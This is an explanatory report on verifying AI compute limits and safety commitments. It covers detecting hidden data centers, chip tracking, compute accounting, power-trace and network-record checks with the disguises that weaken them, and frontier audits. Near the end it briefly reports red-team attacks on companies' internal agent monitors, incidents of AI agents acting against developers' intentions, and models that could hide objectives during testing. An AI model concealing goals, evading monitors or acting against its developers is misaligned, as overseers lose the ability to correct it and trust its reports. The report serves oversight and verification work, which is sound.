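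Four misses are too few to show that the classifier can't detect small sites. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The result above 10 megawatts should also be treated with caution, because classifiers can only be tested on data centers whose locations are already known. A country-wide search would produce false alarms too. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads per million searched.

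The limit near 10 megawatts has a physical explanation, which makes the result more credible. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H100-equivalents produce about 10 megawatts of heat. Large cooling towers become economical at around 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers would be suspicious because towers are usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

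An owner of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center draws unusually constant power day and night, but so does an aluminum smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. An older estimate, which is probably too low, put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, still few enough to investigate. A threshold of 100 kilowatts would include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. The verifier would also need the power company's cooperation. With it, electricity records and satellite images together can narrow the search more than either can alone, because they depend on different signs.

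Deliberate concealment weakens all these checks, as does spreading work over many small sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment and how long each cluster would take to reach 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but the verifier can't rule it out |
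| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | The verifier can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Over 9 months | Hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost 8 years | No distinctive signs outside | No distinctive signs outside |

The detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit will also change with the hardware. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 10-megawatt site holds about 11,750 H100-equivalents, and chips that were twice as efficient would double that. At the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 10 megawatts supports fewer than 5,000, so clusters of less efficient chips are easier to find.

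Hidden clusters matter more when the compute limit is lower. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited run within a year and would probably escape a satellite search. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would need almost 80 years, and even 100,000 chips would need over nine months. Outside detection is therefore reasonably well suited to the highest limits in the treaty proposals but not to the lowest, 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days. For low limits, the verifier has to rely more on sales records, site inventories, and any information from employees or intelligence services.

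### Tracking chips from now on

Small clusters are so difficult to find by searching for buildings that it makes sense to stop new chips from disappearing. Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the verifier would follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any factory whose output nobody could track would have to stop production. The verifier would then only have to search for hidden clusters of chips already sold.

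Tracking individual chips works much better at small scale than satellites do. Thieves could still take some chips in transit, and a small theft matters more when the limit on training is low. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert plant for advanced chips infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex. Even a simpler plant would be easier to find than the small data centers its chips might supply.

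Chips sold before tracking began would lose importance fairly quickly. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the total ever sold will grow at about the same rate, and these older chips would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. They would still work, though, and better algorithms could allow their owners to train more capable models with them. The verifier would still have to trace them through old sales records, declarations and at least one thorough search.

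Because of the same growth, a later start leaves more chips to trace afterwards. A system that had started at the end of 2025 would have left about 20 million H100-equivalents to trace. On this trend, starting a year later would leave about 50 million.

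## What were the known chips used for?

After locating a developer's chips, a verifier has to establish what the developer did with them. Claim 2A, that the known clusters had no large undeclared uses, requires an account of all their chip-hours, and claim 1A requires the entries in that account to be true.

Compute accounting means checking that declared uses add up to all the work the known chips could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the developer declares jobs that used 200 million. The remaining 16 million chip-hours are only 7.4% of the total, but at 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the speed assumed in earlier examples, they are enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold in our rule.

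An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of what the site can provide in 90 days. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to keep its error below about 3%. At a site ten times as large, the error has to stay below 0.3%, because the run still needs the same number of chip-hours. More frequent reports don't solve this, because a developer that hid 3.2% of its chip-hours in every two-week report would have enough for the run after 90 days.

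The chips may have been idle for the 16 million hours. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, 7% of the compute is idle, which covers spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. An honest site could easily show a gap of 7.4%. The verifier should still ask for evidence that the chips were idle, such as low power readings, because a developer could otherwise report any job it didn't want to describe as idle time.

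Accounts can also add up and still be false. Suppose the developer declares 100 million chip-hours for serving customers but needed only 90 million. The other 10 million would be enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, and the total would still match. The verifier therefore needs to know how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem: estimating the best utilization the operator could achieve for a given job and cluster, and the expected power use. An industry average is not precise enough, because utilization varies too much from job to job.

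### How companies would report their use of compute

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal works out in detail the verified compute allocation disclosures that Lifland recommends. A company would keep a database of every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, time, and who started it. For a research job, the entry would point to the code and datasets, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For an inference job, it would give the model, the number of tokens, and the account that made the request. The company would also record whether the outputs later went into training, and keep a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids storing one.

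The company would then convert all the chip-hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human judgment, and estimate the idle share. Larsen and Dean's example comes out like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results going back into training | 2% |
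| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an error estimate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random and weighted by compute, so outsiders could judge whether the label fits.

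Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework published under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They admit that executives could still lie, or that employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for the numbers has good reason to check them, and this internal checking may prove as valuable as the publication.

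Anthropic has already published something similar in a financial filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The filing is a useful precedent, but a verifier couldn't use it for compute accounting because it reports dollars instead of chip-hours, doesn't separate spending by chip type, and doesn't disclose how Anthropic decides the split between uses.

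### What an error of 6% would allow

A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. That figure is projected, not measured, because companies would first have to set up the audit.

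If the figure means 6% of all compute, it's accurate enough for their purpose. In their example of a company under pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% of compute, and an auditor who was wrong by six percentage points could easily distinguish that from 64%. For our rule, the same error is too large. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 13 million chip-hours, enough for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had drastically cut its research and still miss a prohibited run.

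The categories cause a different kind of error. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if the research also improves safety. This covers experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. They concede that this is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labeled as something else.

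That is a sensible aim, but an auditor still has to apply it to particular projects. One team might write a thousand difficult problems to test whether a model deceives its users, and a year later another team might train the next model on them. Although the original work was safety research when the auditor saw it, two honest auditors could classify it differently, which would make a 6% error hard to interpret.

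The broad definition also has a drawback. If safety research counts toward a limit on capabilities work whenever it helps capabilities a little, a company near the limit may do less safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats this as a general problem for accounting standards, which should be hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. The European Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by leaving out safety tests that don't improve the model. But any exemption gives companies a reason to label capabilities work as safety work, and Larsen and Dean expect mislabeling even at companies where nobody intends to deceive. They recommend that companies explicitly deny, in each disclosure, that they have mislabeled capabilities work or moved it to outside chips.

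### Checking the logs

The developer writes the logs, so a verifier needs evidence that the developer can't easily adjust to match them. The available methods are at very different stages of development.

| Check | What it could establish | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings from single chips | Whether a chip is training, doing inference or running something undeclared | Laboratory measurements |
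| Power readings from a whole site | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulations |
| Cloud companies' job records | Whether several smaller jobs belong to one run | An argument from assumptions, with no experiment |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Which data entered and left a group of chips | A design; other industries already use similar recording equipment |
| Re-running declared jobs | Whether a job produced the result the developer declared | A demonstration for inference with a small model; methods for training aren't ready |
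| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, without showing anyone the data | Demonstrations on medium-sized models, for inference |

### Power readings from single chips

Training and inference load a chip differently. During training, chips process a batch of data, update the model's parameters, and repeat, while inference doesn't update the parameters.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognize.

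A chip's built-in sensors are cheaper to use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, in tests on 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs that didn't involve machine learning. But the operator controls these sensors and could fake or replay the readings, so a verifier should rely on them only where it has some reason to trust the operator.

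Disguises weaken both methods. Detection fell to 43% for the hardest case in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, and to between 48% and 88% for a similar case in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with a second test that looks for each parameter update, but only against a disguise they already knew about.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier records a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict how forbidden work might be disguised. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

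One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would add up to more than 11,000 an hour, so a verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once. The rate is a rough estimate, because the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and did declared inference for less than half an hour.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may learn to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training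 that resembles permitted work as closely as possible.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, the alarm was on almost constantly during ordinary computation unrelated to AI. This is manageable for a developer with three declared kinds of work. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to declare and record far more, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works at that scale.

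### Power readings from a whole site

A meter on the site's power supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at once and then all exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

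In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1% of the periods without a large run. The meter has to take only two readings per second. Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only making the training steps extremely uneven consistently defeated the method. The most effective version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. The uneven steps also made training less efficient, and in small experiments on a real chip, this version needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, the 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP left over at our site would be equivalent to only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

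These results come from a simulated data center in which the large run used 90% of the peak AI power. A developer could use the 16 million missing chip-hours by running the whole site for just under a week, which would look like the simulation. It could instead use about 7,400 chips for the full 90 days, and the rhythm would then be faint compared with the site's other power use. To find such a run, the verifier would probably need meters on individual racks. It would also have to investigate harmless jobs with a similar rhythm, such as a large batch of inference that repeats the same steps.

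Classifying workloads as training or inference may become less useful, even if the classification is perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, and a power meter can't show whether the developer later trained a model on the outputs of inference.

### Jobs divided among several accounts

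Cloud companies could probably detect a large run that a developer split among several accounts to stay below a reporting limit, according to Seferis and Fist (2026) in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know their customers' identities, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. They also assume that the developer wants to finish the run within about 18 months.

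Under this method, a cloud company marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers is above a set level. The company or regulator then adds up the computation in the customer's marked jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total crosses the legal threshold, an inspector investigates further.

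Seferis and Fist's best argument is that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, and the job still needs the same computation. Parallel jobs usually have to exchange data too. Experiments with training spread over separate servers have cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist think a frontier run would still exchange enough data to be noticed. Their method fails if developers learn to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

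The method would also flag many honest customers. A company that rented about 3,200 chips for 90 days to run a chatbot would reach 10^25 FLOP and trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. That argument is more convincing for a threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. A more serious weakness is that the method totals compute separately for each customer, so a developer that rents through front companies escapes it unless the identity checks reveal who is behind them.

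### Records of what enters and leaves a cluster

Power readings and job records show roughly what a chip was doing. To identify a particular job, a verifier needs to know its inputs and outputs. The fullest design for this is in Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written with rival states in mind.

The verifier would draw a boundary around a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred for inference, and install a network tap on each connection that crosses it. Each tap copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each piece, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the contents. The developer stores either the traffic or what it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly.

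Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the developer can't produce data that match, it fails the check. It can't make up new data either, because they wouldn't match the hashes the verifier already has. This is a big advantage over ordinary logs, which a company could rewrite just before an audit.

Network records are particularly useful for chips that the developer has declared as inference only. Requests come in from users and answers go out, and the verifier can recompute some of the answers to check that the outgoing traffic contains nothing else. A developer secretly using those chips for reinforcement learning would have to hide the model's attempts in the outgoing traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that recomputing outputs could reduce the capacity for such hidden data to below 0.01%. It also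 estimates that developers would need a year or more to find a way around limits like this, unless AI systems sped up the research. Both figures are one author's judgment.

Declared training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. The verifier has to either draw the boundary around the entire training cluster or tap very fast internal connections. Cankaya suggests examining random samples of the traffic on those connections.

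Products similar to much of the equipment are already on the market. For instance, Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But Cankaya acknowledges that a key component, which removes hidden signals from the traffic, does not yet exist in the simple, tamper-resistant form a treaty would require. The whole scheme also depends on how much of an AI data center's ordinary traffic the verifier could reproduce from its inputs, which is unknown.

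### Re-running a random sample

If a developer declares that a model gave a certain answer, the verifier can run the model on the same request and compare the answers. For training, the verifier could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating everything would take as many chips as the original work, so the verifier would check a random sample.

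If a fraction f of the log entries are false and the verifier checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of entries false, 300 checks find at least one with 95% probability. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Entries checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
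| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the log, so three hundred checks are as informative for a billion entries as for a million. This makes sampling attractive for very large sites. The formula also applies to the 30 projects in Larsen and Dean's disclosures. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged to mislabeled projects, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one, though someone would still have to recognize it as mislabeled.

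The result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can't predict or influence which entries the verifier will choose, and it committed itself to the entries beforehand.
- Each check is an independent draw in which every entry has the same chance of selection.
- A check of a false entry always reveals that it is false, and a true entry always passes.
- Every job has an entry, because a sample from the log can't contain a job that the developer left out.

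The verifier should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because jobs differ greatly in size. An illegal training run might be a single entry among a million small inference jobs, and 300 checks of randomly chosen jobs would then have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Suppose the developer in our example disguised a run of 10^25 FLOP as part of its 200 million declared chip-hours. The run would make up about 3.5% of them, so checking 85 randomly chosen chip-hours would find it with 95% probability. If each check repeated 1,000 chip-hours of work, the checks would take 85,000 chip-hours in total, or about 0.04% of those declared.

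Imperfect checks require larger samples. If a check detects only half of false entries, 300 checks of a log with 1% false entries have a 78% chance of catching at least one, and the verifier needs about 600 to restore the chance to 95%. True entries that fail by accident are a bigger problem. If 1% of them do, 300 checks of an honest log will produce about three failures, as many as perfect checks would find in a log with 1% false entries. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheater could hide false entries among these accidental failures until inspectors got used to accepting failures. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but leaves that procedure to a later version.

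Failures can happen by accident because computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. An exact re-run requires records of the type of chip, the software, how the developer divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact re-runs with a model of 4 billion parameters. Another objection to the draft was that enforcing repeatable results across a fleet would mean redesigning almost all of its software. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and the critic conceded the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya proposes to begin with inference and audit finished models until methods for training are ready.

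Even with exact arithmetic, a developer might also design code or data specifically to pass a partial re-run of training. Baker and colleagues point out this problem and list tests for it among the research still to be done.

Re-running declared work also makes compute accounting more accurate. Kimpson reports that power readings can set a much tighter limit on hidden compute once the verifier can repeat that work. The verifier can then measure how many chip-hours a job needs, and a developer that declared 100 million chip-hours for work that takes 90 million would have to explain the difference.

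### Checking secret work without revealing it

The data behind a hash may include customers' conversations, the model's weights or military work. The developer won't hand these to a rival, and a regulator may not want the responsibility of storing them.

Cankaya proposes a sealed room inside the developer's own data center, connected to the outside only by a few carefully controlled links. It would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system would repeat the sampled work. If they agree, only a short message leaves the room, confirming that the checked entries passed or identifying those that failed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

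The alternative to three systems is a single machine that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried to build one for three decades, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. They did develop a useful precedent, a device that measures a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

This arrangement can leak a little information. A verifier's machine could occasionally give a wrong answer on purpose, and each wrong answer could carry one bit out of the room. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many wrong answers to tolerate. The developer can't insist on zero, because the machine may also make genuine errors.

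Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could eventually replace the room. They let a developer prove that a computation had a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. In the demonstration Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is far too slow to check every request but feasible for a sample. For a fleet of 200,000 chips, Cankaya calculates that 100 additional chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

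The same guarantee for a model 100 times larger would require about 1,000 chips, if the computation required keeps growing as slowly as it has in tests. Current proofs also don't exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and the demonstrations cover inference, so verifiers can't yet use them to determine whether a declared training run was genuine.

### Totals or individual workloads?

Cankaya doubts that totals are enough, because verifiers can learn little from a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, about whether a state ran only approved models or avoided prohibited uses. A data center could report the right amount of inference while half of it served a secret propaganda campaign. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that could identify every pass of data through a model, so that verifiers could check almost any rule the parties might later agree on.

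Larsen and Dean ask a narrower question. They want to limit how much compute goes into improving AI, so they need to verify the total. Their totals come from a log of all jobs, so they use evidence about individual jobs too. They differ from Cankaya mainly in how far the verifier trusts the developer. Larsen and Dean rely on auditors and legal liability to keep a company honest, whereas Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive the verifier.

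Collecting so much evidence has drawbacks. Readers of Cankaya's draft expected many false alarms from AI systems that judge whether a use is prohibited. They also feared that heavy monitoring would drive work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya accepts that hidden data centers would defeat the system and leaves them to other measures. He also asks whether identifying every workload is too ambitious.

The total would be enough for our rule if the verifier could get its error below 3%. But it can't reach that accuracy by adding up the developer's own numbers, because if the developer overstates its jobs, the sum will show no gap. The verifier has to examine some individual jobs to check the total. About a hundred well-chosen checks may be enough, since a prohibited run takes up a noticeable share of the site.

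Rules about how people use a model are much harder to verify by sampling, even with the evidence Cankaya wants to collect. The fleet of 200,000 chips in the example above handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.028% of them broke the rules, that would be nearly 5 million prohibited requests a day, and a developer planning a cyberattack might need only a few thousand.

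## Is a developer keeping its safety commitments?

Safety commitments are a developer's promises to do things such as test its model for weapons risks or protect it from theft, made voluntarily or because a law requires them. A verifier may know where a developer's chips are and what they computed without knowing whether the developer kept these promises. Checking them mostly falls under claim 1B, that the declared uses of compute have the properties the rule requires.

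### Which version of the promise applies?

Many developers set out their commitments in a safety framework, a document that describes which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that make them, lists the frameworks of eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

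Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A decision to continue training could therefore have broken the policy in January but complied with it in March.

Before collecting evidence, a verifier should save dated copies of the developer's safety framework and settle which version applies. It should also record changes between versions, because a regulator deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises will want to know if a developer weakened a promise just before it would have broken it, even if the developer technically kept its word.

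### What would prove each kind of commitment?

The evidence needed to show that a developer has kept a commitment depends on whether it promised to do something, maintain a condition, achieve a result, or refrain from doing something.

| Commitment | Best evidence | What the developer's own report can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act: "We tested the model before release" | Dated test logs, a digital fingerprint of the tested copy, the testers' notes, a repeat of some tests | Which tests the developer claims to have run, and the results it claims | That it tested the model it released, or that it reported every bad result |
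| A state of affairs: "Our model weights are secure against organized criminals" | Inspection of the systems, break-in attempts by outside experts, incident records | Which protections the developer believes it has | Weaknesses it hasn't found, or changes since it wrote the report |
| A result: "The risk of a catastrophe is below our threshold" | The full argument with its data, tests that outsiders designed, studies of the model's internals | The reasoning, which other experts can criticize | That the evidence is complete, or that the risk really is that low |
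| A restraint: "We have paused training" | A chip inventory, job logs, power readings, dated copies of the model | What the developer says it stopped, and when | That nothing similar continued elsewhere |

An act is usually the easiest to verify, because it happens at a particular time and leaves records. A state of affairs can change the day after an inspection. Verifying a result requires expert judgment, so two honest auditors with the same evidence may disagree. To verify a restraint, the auditor has to account for everything the developer could have done instead, which raises the same difficulties as claims 2A and 2B.

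### Learning from the developer's own documents

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. An auditor can compare it with the developer's safety framework without special access. If the developer promised tests in four areas and the system card covers three, the auditor knows to ask about the fourth. The developer may still have tested that area, since developers leave some results out for security reasons.

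*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public documents rarely describe the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can learn more. METR (2025) reviewed drafts, with and without redactions, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR judged the redactions justified on balance, an assessment that readers of the public version couldn't have made.

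For the same review, METR also received written answers, interviewed key employees, and read a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. An internal critique is particularly useful because its writers know where the weak points are and write it before anyone has to defend the report in public.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, separately assesses whether Anthropic gave enough information about each major claim, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. Separating these judgments is sensible, because a developer can be right about a risk without having published enough for anyone else to confirm it.

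### How a frontier AI audit would work

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal for outside audits. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of the most capable AI systems. Under the proposal, auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

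Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They worry that an auditor could be right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company, and give four ways this might happen:

- The auditor tests the main product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The developer changes a filter or gives the model new tools after the audit.
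- Several parts are safe separately but dangerous in combination.
- The public product is well protected, but thieves could steal the model's weights from the research systems.

Hardware matters to an audit of a developer's safety commitments because compute the company has not accounted for may point to a model the auditors have not seen. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much others can rely on an audit.

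| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
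| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals; samples of training and test logs; compute records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
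| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. At both levels, the auditors have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that a developer ran the tests it described and followed its own release procedure, which is enough to verify many commitments to do something. The auditor couldn't confirm that the developer had no secret model.

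They suggest that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, though they call both dates uncertain. Both look optimistic. An AAL-3 auditor would need compute accounts good enough to rule out an undisclosed run, and the methods for checking declared training aren't ready. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty, and Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate implies that this wouldn't be possible before about 2030.

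Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A conclusion would lapse when any of its conditions changed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently look for payment models in which the audited company doesn't pay directly, and to make progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone else to pay.

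They also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that everyone involved disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. The limit might have to be higher for AI because so few frontier developers exist to audit. A public body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

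To be independent, auditors should also choose their own tests and keep them secret from the developer. Developers need protection too, because auditors hold valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The proposal has several co-authors who work at organizations that would probably carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. This gives them relevant experience, but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

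### What the first pilots tested

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced plans for pilot projects, although AVERI doesn't intend to become a large auditor. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in a 2026 pilot linked to AVERI, Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations. The pilot is evidence that a developer can let an evaluator test its model without seeing the prompts, but such a test is only a small part of a company-wide audit.

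In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, might act against their developers' intentions when used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

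Outsiders have also tried to defeat the companies' controls. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If a company has promised to monitor its agents, a test like these is much better evidence than a written description of the monitoring, because the description contains only weaknesses the company already knows about.

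### Can tests prove that a model has no hidden goals?

Suppose a company states that its model has no hidden objectives, and an auditor confirms that the model passed every test. In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this result can't support the company's statement. Their argument has six steps:

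1. Laws and other governance documents increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives, resist loss of human control and have limited catastrophic capabilities.
2. Tests of behavior reveal only what a model does during the test.
3. A model that conceals an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one.
4. Passing the tests therefore can't establish that the objective is absent.
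5. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish the two cases, but independent evaluators usually lack the access they would need to collect it.
6. The methods for studying a model's internals aren't mature enough to fill the gap by themselves.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu drew on 21 laws, policies and similar documents but checked only four against the original text. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with documents and internal reviews, even when outsiders can't verify the underlying claim. Their argument therefore shows that legal compliance doesn't prove safety more convincingly than it shows that the laws demand the impossible.

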